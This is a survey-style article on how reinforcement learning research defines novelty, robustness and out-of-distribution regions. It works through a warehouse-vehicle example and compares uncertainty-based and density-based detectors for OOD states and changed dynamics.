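# Novelty, robustness and out-of-distribution regions in reinforcement learning

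## The regions around a trained agent's experience

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task by acting and receiving numerical rewards. Over many attempts, the agent comes to favour actions that bring more reward, without being told which action is correct. Researchers have trained agents this way to play chess and Go and to solve a Rubik's cube with a robotic hand.

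Once an agent performs well enough, engineers usually freeze what it has learned and deploy it. The agent then returns an action in every situation it meets, whether or not training contained anything similar. Haider, Schmoeller Roza and colleagues (2021) start from this property in *Domain Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* and are most concerned about it where safety is at stake. A warehouse vehicle trained only in empty aisles will still produce a steering command when a person steps in front of it, and nothing in the command shows that the situation is unfamiliar.

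In *Can you trust your Agent?*, Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a box and carry it to a target. It succeeded in 99 of 100 attempts. When they doubled each dimension of the box without retraining the agent, it succeeded in 14 of 100 attempts. In 52, the box fell to the floor, or to the table from more than 10 cm up.

One precaution is to raise an alarm whenever the agent meets something new, on the assumption that anything new is dangerous. Fraunhofer's *Out-of-distribution detection for reinforcement learning* (2022) describes this assumption as quite limiting. In its example, an agent that has learned to stack cubes can manage a larger cube but not a sphere, though both are new to it. In the robot-arm experiment, however, the agent succeeded 56 times with a sphere and 14 times with the larger box. Stacking is a different task, so this result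 does not refute the example, but it does suggest that intuition is a poor guide to which novelties are harmless.

### The task as a Markov decision process

The usual model of such a task is the Markov decision process (MDP), which Haider and colleagues write as a tuple $(S, A, R, P, \mu_0)$. $S$ is the set of states, for instance all the positions a vehicle can occupy, and $A$ is the set of actions, such as driving one cell north. The transition dynamics $P(s, a, s')$ give the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. $R$ gives the reward for each step, and $\mu_0$ gives the probability of each starting state. The model assumes that the current state contains everything about the past that is relevant to the future.

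The agent's policy, $\pi(a \mid s)$, is the probability that it chooses action $a$ in state $s$. The goal of training is a policy with a high expected return. The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode (one run through the task), usually with later rewards discounted. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in an episode.

A policy and an environment together produce a visitation distribution, the share of time the agent spends in each state over very many episodes. This distribution can change while the environment stays the same. If one policy usually takes the northern aisle of a building and another the southern, their position logs differ considerably, even though the building and $P$ are the same.

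An agent's sensors often give it an observation $o$ rather than the state $s$ itself. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) calls the probability $p(o \mid s)$ the observation mechanism. Under partial observability, the current observation omits information relevant to what happens next, so the agent may also need earlier observations. For example, a vehicle that senses only the four cells around it receives the same observation in two identical aisles.

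### The six terms

Haider and colleagues define six terms for the situations around an agent's experience. Their definitions are verbal, and the set notation below is a reconstruction. $T$ is the training environment, $K$ is the known part of it, $D$ is what the agent can reach after deployment, and $H$ is what it has to handle.

| Term | Definition | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Training environment | All the situations the agent can encounter during training | $T$ |
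| Known environment | States the agent has already explored | $K$, a subset of $T$ |
| Testing environment | The region the agent can reach after deployment | $D$ |
| Novelty region | What the agent can explore during training | $T \setminus K$ |
| Robustness region | Novel states the agent has to handle | $H \cap (D \setminus T)$ or $H \cap (D \setminus K)$ |
| Out-of-distribution (OOD) region | Samples from a different distribution | None without a choice of distribution |

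Two of these definitions need interpretation. Taken literally, the definition of the novelty region includes states the agent has already explored, since it could explore them; only the word "novelty" implies that they are excluded. The robustness region depends on what "novel" means, which the definition leaves open. Haider and colleagues warn on their poster that using such concepts in reinforcement learning "can lead to multiple interpretations", and in the abstract of the full paper, *Domain Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, they write that existing approaches struggle to provide clear boundaries in safety-critical problems.

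### A warehouse with 100 cells

The poster uses the example of an automated guided vehicle that has to reach a destination in a warehouse without collisions. In a small version invented here, the floor is a grid of 100 cells, and the state is the cell in which the vehicle stands. During training, shelves fill 20 cells, so the vehicle can reach 80, of which it visits 60. The other 20 reachable cells are the novelty region, perhaps a side aisle that no delivery route used. After deployment, workers remove a shelf that covered ten cells, so the vehicle can now reach 90.

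| Group of cells | Number | Visited in training | Reachable in training | Reachable after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explored aisles | 60 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Unexplored aisles | 20 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Floor under the removed shelf | 10 | No | No | Yes |
| Floor under the remaining shelves | 10 | No | No | No |

Suppose the operator wants the vehicle to cope wherever it can go. If "novel" means new compared with the training environment, the robustness region is the ten cells that opened when the shelf was removed ($D \setminus T$). If it means new to the agent, the region is all 30 cells that the vehicle can reach but has never visited ($D \setminus K$). "Novel" could also refer back to the novelty region, in which case the robustness region is only the 20 cells in the unexplored aisles. That would be odd for a concept of robustness, because it leaves out the one part of the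 building that has changed.

A safety engineer who settles on ten cells would test the vehicle around the missing shelf, but not in the 20 aisle cells that were open throughout training and that the vehicle never entered. There is no guarantee that it behaves better in those 20 cells.

Haider and colleagues (2024) distinguish the causes behind the two groups. The 20 unexplored cells are unknown because the vehicle did not explore them in training, and the ten opened cells are unknown because the environment changed after training. The paper counts lack of exploration among the "known unknowns", because the trainers could have uncovered the problem in the training environment, and changes in the environment among the "unknown unknowns". It also names another cause, insufficient learning, which the grid does not show. A vehicle may have passed through a cell during training without learning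 anything useful there, or later training may have overwritten what it learned.

The counts also depend on what the state includes. If it includes a map of the shelves as well as the vehicle's position, no state with the new map occurred in training, or could have. All 90 reachable states are then new, and the known region that the vehicle meets after deployment is empty. If the vehicle senses only its four neighbouring cells, even some of the ten opened cells will produce observations it has received many times before.

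The counts also miss changes in transition dynamics. In an explored cell next to where the shelf used to be, trying to drive towards the shelf once left the vehicle in place. The same action now moves it forward onto open floor, but the cell is still in the known region under every interpretation above. Such cases are a reason to classify hazards by the component of the MDP they alter, as Haider and colleagues go on to propose.

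### Four criteria under one set of names

More careful wording would settle whether the robustness region has ten cells or 30, but the six terms would still be defined by four different criteria: experience, possibility, requirement and statistics.

The known region is defined by what the agent experienced in training, so it can be determined from a log of the training run. *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?* (2025), which studies whether agents can join pieces of separate training trajectories into new routes, applies this criterion using the set of all states that occur in the training trajectories. It labels a test "open" if efficient solutions are likely to leave that set and "closed" if they can stay inside it. The label depends on the training run as well as the test, so an open test would have been closed if the training trajectories had covered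 practically the whole space.

The training environment consists of the states that an agent could possibly reach. *Explore-Go* (Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues, 2024) defines a state as reachable if some sequence of actions leads to it from the training tasks with a probability above zero. This condition is very weak. Agents often explore by picking a random action with a small probability $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and four actions, an action that the policy would never choose has a probability of 0.025 at each step. A cell ten such steps away along a single path is reachable, but the chance of taking those ten steps in a row is about one in $10^{16}$, so no training run would ever get there. The cell is in the novelty region by definition, but for practical purposes it is unreachable.

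People set the requirements for what the agent has to handle. These may come from a customer's contract or from the operational design domain, the conditions under which the designers state that the system is meant to work. If the operator fences off half of the ten opened cells, the robustness region shrinks, even though the agent and its training are unchanged. The requirements are not recorded in a training log or a map of the floor.

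The statistical criterion, a different distribution, is the hardest to define because one must first specify which distribution. Wibowo and colleagues found that reinforcement learning researchers use "distributional shift" for differences between trajectories, between visitation distributions, or between a stored dataset and the data an agent gathers later. Under some of these meanings, a shift can occur without any new states. Suppose the vehicle went to the loading dock on 5 per cent of its training trips, but goes there on half of its trips after deployment. The visitation distribution has changed even though every cell on the route is known. This difference cannot be located at any single position in the log.

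The reverse case, new states without a new distribution, is common in research on generalisation. In *Explore-Go*, the agent trains on a limited number of tasks drawn from a distribution and is then tested on further tasks from the same distribution. A test task may have a background colour that never appeared in training, and since no action can change the background, every state in that task is unreachable from the training tasks. Weltevrede and colleagues still class this as in-distribution generalisation, because the starting states for training and testing come from the same distribution. The missing shelf could be in-distribution in the same sense, if the trainers regarded the warehouse as one of many layouts they might have drawn.

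*Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Projective Quasimetric Planning* (2025) has the opposite usage. It trains a classifier to separate in-distribution from out-of-distribution states in order to tell reachable states from unreachable ones. The positive examples are states from a dataset, and the negative examples are artificial states generated around them. The classifier's training therefore treats visited, reachable and in-distribution states as a single category.

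"Novelty" has also been used in different senses. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) uses it for a change to the environment after training, and calls a change that makes the best solutions shorter on average a "shortcut novelty". Removing a shelf would be a shortcut novelty if it opened a quicker route. The 20 unexplored aisles would not be novelties in this sense because they have not changed, although they make up the whole novelty region in the 2021 sense. In *Can you trust your Agent?*, Haider and colleagues themselves use novel, unknown and OOD interchangeably for situations that did not occur during training. By that usage, all 30 unvisited cells are out of distribution.

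Because the criteria are independent, the regions overlap. An unexplored aisle through which the vehicle must be able to drive is in the novelty region and, on the wider reading, in the robustness region too. A cell under the removed shelf may be in the robustness region alone or in the OOD region as well. A state's label under one criterion is a poor guide to how well the agent will do there. Weltevrede and colleagues trained agents on a small cross-shaped grid with four tasks, each with its own background colour and starting position, and tested them on a background colour absent from training. An agent that learned from all the reachable states generalised, but one that learned mainly from the states along the best routes did not, plausibly because the colour alone was enough to predict the right action on those routes. Neither agent could reach the test states during training. They differed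 in how much of the novelty region they had explored and learned from.

### When a state counts as visited

Experience looks like the easiest of the four criteria to apply, and in a grid, a log of where the agent has been is nearly enough. But a single visit to a cell is weak evidence that the agent has learned what to do there, and Haider and colleagues count very rare events, as well as events that never occurred, under lack of exploration. Some exploration methods treat experience as a matter of degree. They give the agent a bonus of $N(s,a)^{-1/2}$, where $N(s,a)$ is the number of times it has taken action $a$ in state $s$, so the bonus is 1 after the first time and 0.1 after the hundredth. Turning this scale into a known region requires choosing how many visits are enough.

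When states are continuous, the log alone doesn't determine which states are known. A real vehicle has a position in metres, a speed and a heading, and it will practically never return to exactly the same combination. If "known" means an exact match, the known region has no volume and nearly every state after deployment is novel, even on a route the vehicle has driven a thousand times. The usual solution is to choose a distance $d$ and a threshold $\theta$, and to count a state $s$ as known if $d(s, s') \le \theta$ for some visited state $s'$. Haider and colleagues give the straight-line distance between state vectors as the simplest choice.

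When novelty is measured by distance from visited states, the designer chooses both the distance measure and the threshold. Suppose an agent has visited a state 12.0 m along an aisle at a speed of 1.0 m/s. A new state at 12.3 m and the same speed is 0.3 away, and another at 12.0 m and 1.5 m/s is 0.5 away, so the first is more familiar. If position is recorded in centimetres instead, the first distance becomes 30 while the second stays at 0.5. The second state is now more familiar, and changing the threshold cannot restore the original order. Scaling position and speed by their usual spread removes the dependence on units, but it is still a judgement about which differences matter. Straight-line distance also ignores shelves, so it can treat two positions 30 cm apart as close even though they may lie in different aisles.

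An alternative is to measure how uncertain the agent's own learned model is. Epistemic uncertainty comes from too little data and would shrink with more, while aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the environment. If the vehicle's wheels slip on one in ten passes over a worn patch of floor, a thousand passes will give a very good estimate of the slip rate but will not predict whether the wheels slip on the next pass. Epistemic uncertainty should be high in an unexplored aisle and low on the worn patch after those thousand passes, so it is the relevant kind for locating the boundary of the agent's experience. A detector that also responds to aleatoric uncertainty would keep raising alarms at the worn patch.

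In *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues (2019) found that uncertainty estimates could be used to distinguish in-distribution from out-of-distribution samples. They compared bootstrap methods, which train several predictors on different resamples of the data and measure how much their predictions differ, with dropout methods, which switch off random parts of one network and measure the spread of its outputs. The bootstrap estimates tended to be more reliable over the course of training.

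An agent can still have low uncertainty about an aisle it has never entered, because its network may extend a pattern there, correctly or wrongly, with the same confidence. A larger known region also does not always mean more accurate knowledge. Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues (2024), in *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation*, added random transitions to the training data of an agent in a small four-room maze. The agent did slightly better in mazes it had not trained on, but its estimates of future reward became less accurate on average across all the states of the training mazes.

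## Defining the boundary by what the agent has visited

The most direct way to get a single boundary is to keep the experience criterion and drop the other three. Anything the agent did not visit in training is then out of distribution. In the warehouse, all 30 unvisited cells that the vehicle can now reach would fall outside the boundary.

The argument for the rule is that evidence about the agent's behavior comes only from places it has visited. Training corrects the agent using only the rewards and next states it received, and its success rate is measured on the trips it made. In a cell it has never entered, its command is an extrapolation that may be correct but hasn't been tested. Supporters of the rule can therefore accept that the agent often succeeds in unfamiliar places. An engineer can also apply the rule using training data alone, without predicting which shelf someone will remove.

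*Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues, 2020) formally defines the in-distribution set as the state-action pairs $(s, a)$ that the agent used in training. Every other pair is out of distribution. Because the pairs include actions, some can be out of distribution even in a familiar cell. If the vehicle has crossed a cell a thousand times heading north but has never turned west there, turning west is out of distribution.

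### Measuring familiarity

Visit counts work on a small grid, but with continuous states a detector has to judge how close a new state lies to the visited ones. Kernel density estimation does this by placing a small bump of width $h$ on each of the $n$ visited states $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and adding the bumps up:

$$\hat{p}(x) = \frac{1}{n h^d} \sum_{i=1}^{n} K\left(\frac{x - x_i}{h}\right)$$

Here $d$ is the number of dimensions and $K$ is the shape of the bump. The anomaly score is $-\log \hat{p}(x)$, which is high where few visited states are nearby. Very narrow bumps make almost every new state look unfamiliar, while very wide ones fill in the gaps between aisles. The method also degrades as the number of dimensions grows, according to *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026), a benchmark for such detectors.

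The Mahalanobis distance summarises the visited states by their mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much each quantity varies and which quantities vary together. The score is

$$z(x) = (x - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x - \mu).$$

Switching from metres to centimetres rescales $x$, $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ together, so the score stays the same. The score can also be high when each value is ordinary but the combination is unusual. Suppose the vehicle usually drives faster the further it is from the loading dock, with a correlation of 0.9. A state one standard deviation above average in both distance and speed scores about 1, while a state one standard deviation above average in distance and one below in speed scores 20.

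However, a single mean and covariance can describe only one elliptical cloud. If the vehicle drives equally often in two aisles on either side of a shelf, its mean position is under the shelf. When workers remove the shelf, the newly opened floor gets some of the lowest anomaly scores in the building, although the vehicle has never driven there. Kernel density estimation avoids this mistake if the bumps are narrower than the gap between the aisles.

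Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Anomaly Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used the features that a policy network computes just before it chooses an action. They fitted a separate distribution to these features for each action and scored a state by the distance from its features to the nearest distribution. If the features follow a normal distribution, the threshold for calling a state anomalous comes from statistical tables, so the method needs no examples of anomalies.

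The tests used Atari games, with equal numbers of normal and abnormal frames. For an agent trained on Breakout, the detector was right about 50 per cent of the time when the abnormal frames came from Asterix or Space Invaders, which is no better than chance. A robust version, which estimates each cloud from its most tightly clustered data points, reached 91 and 89 per cent. But for an agent trained on Asterix, the robust version was right only 46 per cent of the time on frames from Space Invaders. Frames from a different game are highly unfamiliar inputs, so these failures are hard to attribute to borderline cases.

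A third measure uses disagreement within an ensemble of $K$ predictors. If each one estimates $Q_k(s,a)$, the return to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$, the score is the variance of the estimates around their mean $\bar{Q}$:

$$u(s,a) = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \left(Q_k(s,a) - \bar{Q}(s,a)\right)^2$$

The predictors should agree where they had plenty of training data and disagree where they had little. The variance of their estimates measures this disagreement. Two predictors that estimate 90 and 92 give a variance of 1, and two that estimate 60 and 100 give 400. Sedlmeier and colleagues rely on an earlier result that epistemic uncertainty is roughly inversely proportional to the density of the training data, which would make disagreement an indirect measure of density.

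### The experiments of Sedlmeier and colleagues

The first test environment was a grid of 12 by 4 cells, divided into two rooms by a wall with two openings. In training, the agent started in one of the five leftmost columns and had to reach a goal in one of the five rightmost. Seven further configurations each shifted the range of starting columns one more step to the right and the range of goal columns one more step to the left, until the two ranges had swapped sides. The second environment was a version of LunarLander, a simulated rocket landing with continuous states. In training, the landing pad was in the upper left, and five further configurations moved it towards the lower right.

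Sedlmeier and colleagues compared three ways of estimating uncertainty: a bootstrap network with ten output heads, the same network with a fixed random "prior" network added to its outputs, and a form of dropout that learns its dropout rates. They flagged a sample as out-of-distribution when its uncertainty exceeded the mean over the training data by more than one standard deviation. They scored each method by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged samples that are out-of-distribution) and recall (the share of out-of-distribution samples that are flagged).

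On the grid, the two bootstrap methods scored from 0.674 on the configuration closest to training to 0.958 on the fifth configuration. On LunarLander, the best score was 0.903, from the bootstrap with a prior on the most altered configuration. Dropout scored between 0.020 and 0.738 on the grid and between 0.280 and 0.484 on LunarLander. The bootstrap's advantage is consistent with the group's earlier paper, *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The bootstrap's uncertainty also rose as the agent's return fell, so greater unfamiliarity coincided with worse performance in these two tasks. With dropout, uncertainty fell sharply between the second and third grid configurations even though the return also fell.

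The low end of the bootstrap range, 0.674, is weak evidence about the detector because the labels do not follow the paper's own definition. Sedlmeier and colleagues define the boundary by state-action pairs, but they labelled every sample from an altered configuration as out of distribution. In the first altered grid, 16 of the 25 combinations of starting column and goal column were also possible in training, so a detector that followed the definition perfectly would score lower for not flagging samples from those combinations. A detector that flagged everything would score 0.667 if the two classes were equally large, which is almost as high as 0.674. The 0.958 is much better evidence. The state includes the position of the goal, and no training goal lay in the columns that the fifth configuration used, so every state in it was new.

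The threshold would also produce many false alarms. If uncertainty on the training data followed a normal distribution, about 16 per cent of those samples would exceed the threshold, and a vehicle on an ordinary trip of 100 steps would set off about 16 alarms. Engineers can raise the threshold, but the detector will then miss more unfamiliar states. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that missed alarms can lead to hazardous operation, while false alarms can cause needless shutdowns and teach operators to ignore alerts.

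### Mixed results in later comparisons

Later studies mostly report AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random anomalous case above a random normal one, where 0.5 is chance. In *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2021) changed physical constants such as gravity in two simulated control tasks and corrupted the images of a video game. They kept the versions in which the trained agent failed. When they quadrupled the length of the pole in CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, an ensemble reached 0.993 in its best run and averaged 0.883 over five. On Pendulum, the ensemble's best result was 0.619, and dropout did better with 0.727. They concluded that ensembles worked best overall.

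Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues (2022) found less favourable results in *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning*. Their out-of-distribution test replaced every state with random noise, which ought to be easy to detect, but both ensembles and dropout detected it poorly. The ensembles' uncertainty also did not reliably fall as training went on, as the method assumes it will. These ensembles consisted of separate networks, whereas Sedlmeier and colleagues used ten heads on shared layers. The tests differed too, so it is hard to tell which difference explains the conflicting results.

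Two other methods passed the noise test. Deep kernel learning uses a network to compute features and feeds them to a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training data. Evidential networks estimate the density of the training data in feature space and treat it as an amount of evidence. Both measure familiarity explicitly, whereas an ensemble infers it from disagreement among its members. The results are therefore stronger evidence against ensembles than against using familiarity as a criterion.

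In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag and colleagues tested eight detectors on nine kinds of fault in LunarLander, comparing each faulty run with a normal run at the same time step. Averaged over the faults, kernel density estimation had an AUROC of 0.730, ensemble disagreement about the next state 0.720 and Mahalanobis distance 0.649. These averages come from one environment and one policy, and scores varied widely between faults. For example, density estimation scored 0.997 when the observed states shifted abruptly to a new range.

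Simple measures may work as well as more elaborate ones. In *DEEDEE*, Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025) used only the mean of an episode and its similarity to a summary of the training data. They report matching or beating current detectors with about 600 times less computation.

### Novelty as a reward and novelty as an alarm

Researchers also use familiarity scores during training for the opposite purpose, to encourage the agent to visit unfamiliar states. An agent that repeats what already works may never find anything better, so researchers add exploration bonuses such as the count-based $N(s,a)^{-1/2}$. Random network distillation provides a similar bonus when states never repeat exactly. *Exploring Unknown States with Action Balance* (2020) describes it as turning counting into supervised learning. A predictor $\hat{f}$ learns to reproduce the outputs of a target network $f$, which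 has fixed random weights, on the states the agent visits. The bonus is the predictor's remaining squared error, $\lVert \hat{f}(s) - f(s) \rVert^2$.

The method's original paper, *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018), illustrates this with images of handwritten digits. The predictor trained on many zeros and a varying number of examples of another digit. Its error on new images of that other digit was smaller when it had trained on more examples of the digit.

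An agent can use a high novelty score to decide where to explore during training, and when to stop or hand over to a person after deployment. With a novelty bonus, the warehouse vehicle would probably have explored the side aisles, and those 20 cells would now be inside the boundary. It still could not have reached the ten cells under the shelf, however large the bonus.

A novelty score that works well as an exploration bonus can still make a poor alarm. A bonus should fade as the agent explores, and *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) reports that the distillation error disappears over time as the predictor adapts. The paper considers this a serious drawback even for exploration. If the predictor kept learning after deployment, the alarm would stop going off after enough encounters with a hazard, whether or not the policy had learned to deal with it. Engineers can prevent this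 by freezing the predictor. An alarm also needs a threshold with a stable meaning, while a bonus only needs to rank states roughly. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) points out that the error is an unnormalised distance, not a visit count, and that the rate at which it shrinks with repeated visits is not well defined.

### Objections to the visited set

The visited set depends on the policy and on how long training lasted, so the same cell can be in distribution for one vehicle and out of distribution for another trained in the same building. Defenders of this definition can accept this, because the boundary is meant to describe the agent, not the building. However, a detector is then valid only for the agent whose data it came from. Zhang and colleagues had to keep re-estimating their detector during training because the network's features changed with the policy.

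Training length is a harder problem, because a longer run can bring a remote cell inside the boundary through a single chance visit. Counts and densities reduce the problem by treating a cell visited once as only slightly familiar, but they still need a threshold.

Another objection is that neural networks can be confident about inputs unlike anything in their training data. Charpentier and colleagues cite a proof that this happens with a common type of policy network when inputs are extreme, and note that a finite ensemble offers no guarantee against it. The defenders' best reply is to use a measure that must rise with distance from the data, as deep kernel learning and evidential networks do. This addresses unfamiliar states, but when Charpentier and colleagues disturbed the agent's actions, none of their four methods offered a guarantee.

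The most damaging objection is that a boundary based on visited states can miss changes in transition dynamics. Suppose someone polishes the floor of an explored aisle, so that the vehicle needs twice the distance to stop. The vehicle is still in cells it has visited hundreds of times, at speeds it has often driven, so its familiarity scores can stay normal until it hits something. The benchmark by Mittag and colleagues includes two such faults. In one, the detector receives observations that are several steps old. Each is an ordinary state, so a density detector has no unusual state to flag, and the best of the eight detectors scored only 0.697. In the other, the lander moves abnormally only when its main engine fires, and the best score was 0.636.

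Density estimation can detect changed dynamics once they carry the agent into unfamiliar states, which they often do before long. When Mittag and colleagues made the lander's controls stick, it was the best of eight detectors, with an AUROC of 0.919. But its first alarm came 45 steps after the fault on average, and a threshold low enough to catch 95 per cent of the faulty steps would also have flagged 51 per cent of the normal ones. Because it was detecting the states the lander had drifted into, it would be little help if the first unfamiliar state were a collision.

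It is better to define experience by whole transitions $(s, a, s')$ than by states alone. On the polished floor, the vehicle brakes and ends up further along the aisle than it ever did when braking at that speed in training. The transition is new even though both states are familiar. The agent is still trusted only where it has experience, but this approach requires learning how the environment normally responds to each action.

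## Adapting the vocabulary of supervised learning

The missing shelf lets the vehicle reach new places, while the polished floor changes how it moves in places it has already visited. Several researchers have tried to name such differences with terms from supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples labelled with the correct answer.

### The terms for labelled images

*Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) treats each example as an input $X$ with a label $Y$, and a dataset as a joint distribution $P(X, Y)$. One of its illustrations is a "not-hotdog detector". A slightly larger version is a classifier trained on colour photographs of hot dogs and steaks, where $X$ is a photograph and $Y$ is either "hot dog" or "steak".

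Let $P'$ be the distribution of the data that the classifier receives after training. In covariate shift, the inputs change but the labels do not, so $P(X) \neq P'(X)$ and $P(Y) = P'(Y)$. This would happen if the classifier received pencil sketches of hot dogs and steaks. In semantic shift, the labels change, so $P(Y) \neq P'(Y)$. Photographs of cats would cause this, and they would also change $P(X)$ because cats look different from food. Users normally expect a classifier to recognise a sketched hot dog, but the classifier should decline to label a cat because it has no correct label for one.

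The formula for semantic shift covers more than new classes. If hot dogs rise from 50 to 90 per cent of the photographs, $P(Y)$ changes even though every photograph still belongs to a known class. But research on detection is mostly about new classes.

Yang and colleagues use the two kinds of shift to distinguish several tasks that researchers had often confused. They group these tasks under the term "generalized out-of-distribution detection."

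| Task | What the program has to find | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Sensory anomaly detection | Inputs with covariate shift | Flag the sketches |
| Semantic anomaly detection | Inputs outside the class defined as normal | With hot dogs as normal, flag steaks and cats |
| Novelty detection | Inputs from classes absent from training | Flag the cats, perhaps to learn from them later |
| Open-set recognition | New classes, while still classifying the known ones | Tell hot dogs from steaks and reject cats |
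| OOD detection | Usually the same as open-set recognition | The same, usually with cats from another dataset |
| Outlier detection | Items unlike the rest of a given collection | Find one cat in a pile of 1,000 food photographs |

Open-set recognition and OOD detection differ mainly in how researchers test them, as *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (2024) also notes. Even for images, researchers do not entirely agree on what OOD means. Yang, Zhou and Liu report in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* that some leave covariate-shifted inputs, like the sketches, out of their tests, while others count them as OOD.

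The 2021 survey also comments briefly on reinforcement learning, and gives an alternative definition of OOD detection as finding the samples to which a model cannot, or is not meant to, generalise. Many game-playing agents are not meant to work in any other environment, so Yang and colleagues suggest that for them "distribution" should mean the distribution of inputs, $P(X)$. Such an agent should not act whenever its environment differs from the training environment. For the warehouse vehicle, new lighting would then be out of distribution. Later work on reinforcement learning mostly used "out of distribution" for changes in dynamics instead.

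### What does not carry over

The most obvious obstacle is that an agent's data have no labels. A photograph of a hot dog has one correct label, but a vehicle may be able to pass a shelf equally well on either side, and two well-trained vehicles may choose differently. Many policies can be equally good, as Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2023) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, so there is no set of correct classes for an anomaly to fall outside.

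Actions can partly stand in for labels. The detector by Zhang and colleagues, for example, fits a separate distribution of network features to each action. But the vehicle can drive in the same four directions after deployment as before, so no new class of action can appear. The frequencies of the actions can change, but they also change when the vehicle has more deliveries at the north end of the building.

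The data also come in sequences, in which a vehicle's state depends on the states before it. The food photographs, by contrast, are usually assumed to be independent draws from the same distribution, so an engineer can shuffle them without losing anything. If the vehicle's log puts it 12 m along an aisle and, a tenth of a second later, at 40 m, both positions are ordinary but the jump is impossible. This is a contextual anomaly, a value that is abnormal only given what surrounds it. An agent's log is a time series, and Yang and colleagues note that contextual anomalies often occur in time series, but their scheme leaves out such anomalies.

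In reinforcement learning, the agent's policy also influences which data it receives later, whereas misclassifying one photograph has no effect on the next. *Towards Anomaly Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller, Illium and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which someone has moved a shelf, so an agent drives over it. Products fall off, block the way and damage the agent. This one change produces several unfamiliar situations, and another policy might have avoided all of them by taking a different aisle.

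This makes detectors harder to test. Mittag and colleagues simulated sensor faults by corrupting recordings of normal runs, but for faults in the actions or the dynamics they had to run the policy live, because the states it visits depend on how it interacts with the fault. Strictly speaking, the same applies to sensor faults. A vehicle that steers by faulty position readings ends up somewhere else, which a corrupted recording of a normal trip cannot reproduce.

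Finally, a single input in reinforcement learning is often not enough to tell whether anything is wrong. We can tell that a cat is neither a hot dog nor a steak without seeing other photographs, but a vehicle 12 m along an aisle at 1 m/s could be on either the dry floor or the polished one. Haider and colleagues therefore label whole scenarios. If $M_A$ is the training MDP and $\Gamma$ is a semantic perturbation of it, samples from $M_A$ are in distribution and samples from $\Gamma(M_A)$ are out of distribution (OOD). In their tests, they disturb the environment at a random moment in each episode and label every later transition OOD. The same state can therefore have either label, so a detector that uses only states cannot label both cases correctly.

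Their definition does not specify how strong a perturbation has to be. They concentrate on the two extremes, expecting no alarm for minor perturbations that do not affect the agent's performance and an alarm for severe ones that do. A floor that lengthens the stopping distance by 20 per cent could fall anywhere between these extremes.

### Familiar and unfamiliar contexts

A year earlier, Müller and colleagues had instead kept the general term "anomaly detection" and asked what it should mean for an agent. In their view, most existing work was ordinary pattern recognition on data that happened to come from an agent, rather than reinforcement learning. Researchers had added random noise to observations, flipped images vertically, or inserted frames from another game. A standard computer vision model could very likely detect such images without any information about actions or their consequences.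 Müller and colleagues wanted subtler anomalies that arise within the environment, such as road workers or a traffic sign that the agent has never seen.

They proposed to define the task through contexts. A context $c$ determines the states and the transition dynamics, and it can change in the middle of an episode. The set of all contexts divides into normal ones, $C_{\text{normal}}$, and anomalous ones, $C_{\text{anomalous}}$. A detector needs a density $p$ such that

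$$p(c) > p(c') \quad \text{for all } c \in C_{\text{normal}},\ c' \in C_{\text{anomalous}}.$$

The agent cannot observe the context directly and has to infer it. The training data also usually cover only some of the normal contexts.

Suppose the vehicle was trained on dry and damp floors, and the operator also regards a dusty floor as normal, but not a polished one. The detector then has to score the dusty floor higher than the polished floor without data from either, and the training data does not guarantee that order. The definition describes how a good detector would score contexts once someone has divided them into normal and abnormal, but not how to divide them. It still handles the polished floor better than a definition based on visited states, because a familiar position can belong to an unfamiliar context.

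Müller and colleagues also identify a conflict between generalisation and detection. Engineers often train agents to ignore anything irrelevant to the task, such as the landscape beside a motorway, but a car trained this way may also ignore signs of a forest fire. They suggest that an agent should be able to act sensibly in a new situation and still report it. This differs significantly from the alternative definition in Yang and colleagues' survey, under which only the samples that a model cannot or is not meant to generalise to need detecting. Under that definition, a classifier that recognises sketched hot dogs would not need to flag them, whereas the agent that Müller and colleagues describe would flag the change even if it could cope with it.

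### The case for adapting the terms anyway

Despite these differences, a common vocabulary is useful because without one it can be hard to tell what a detector has detected. Danesh and Fern introduced the term "out-of-distribution dynamics detection" in 2021, along with a benchmark. Müller and colleagues and Haider and colleagues both describe the benchmark as consisting only of sensor noise, but Aljaafari and colleagues list four sensor faults and four changes in dynamics in it, including wind and gravity. They may be describing different versions. A reader who knows only that a detector did well at "OOD dynamics detection" cannot tell whether it was ever tested on a change in dynamics.

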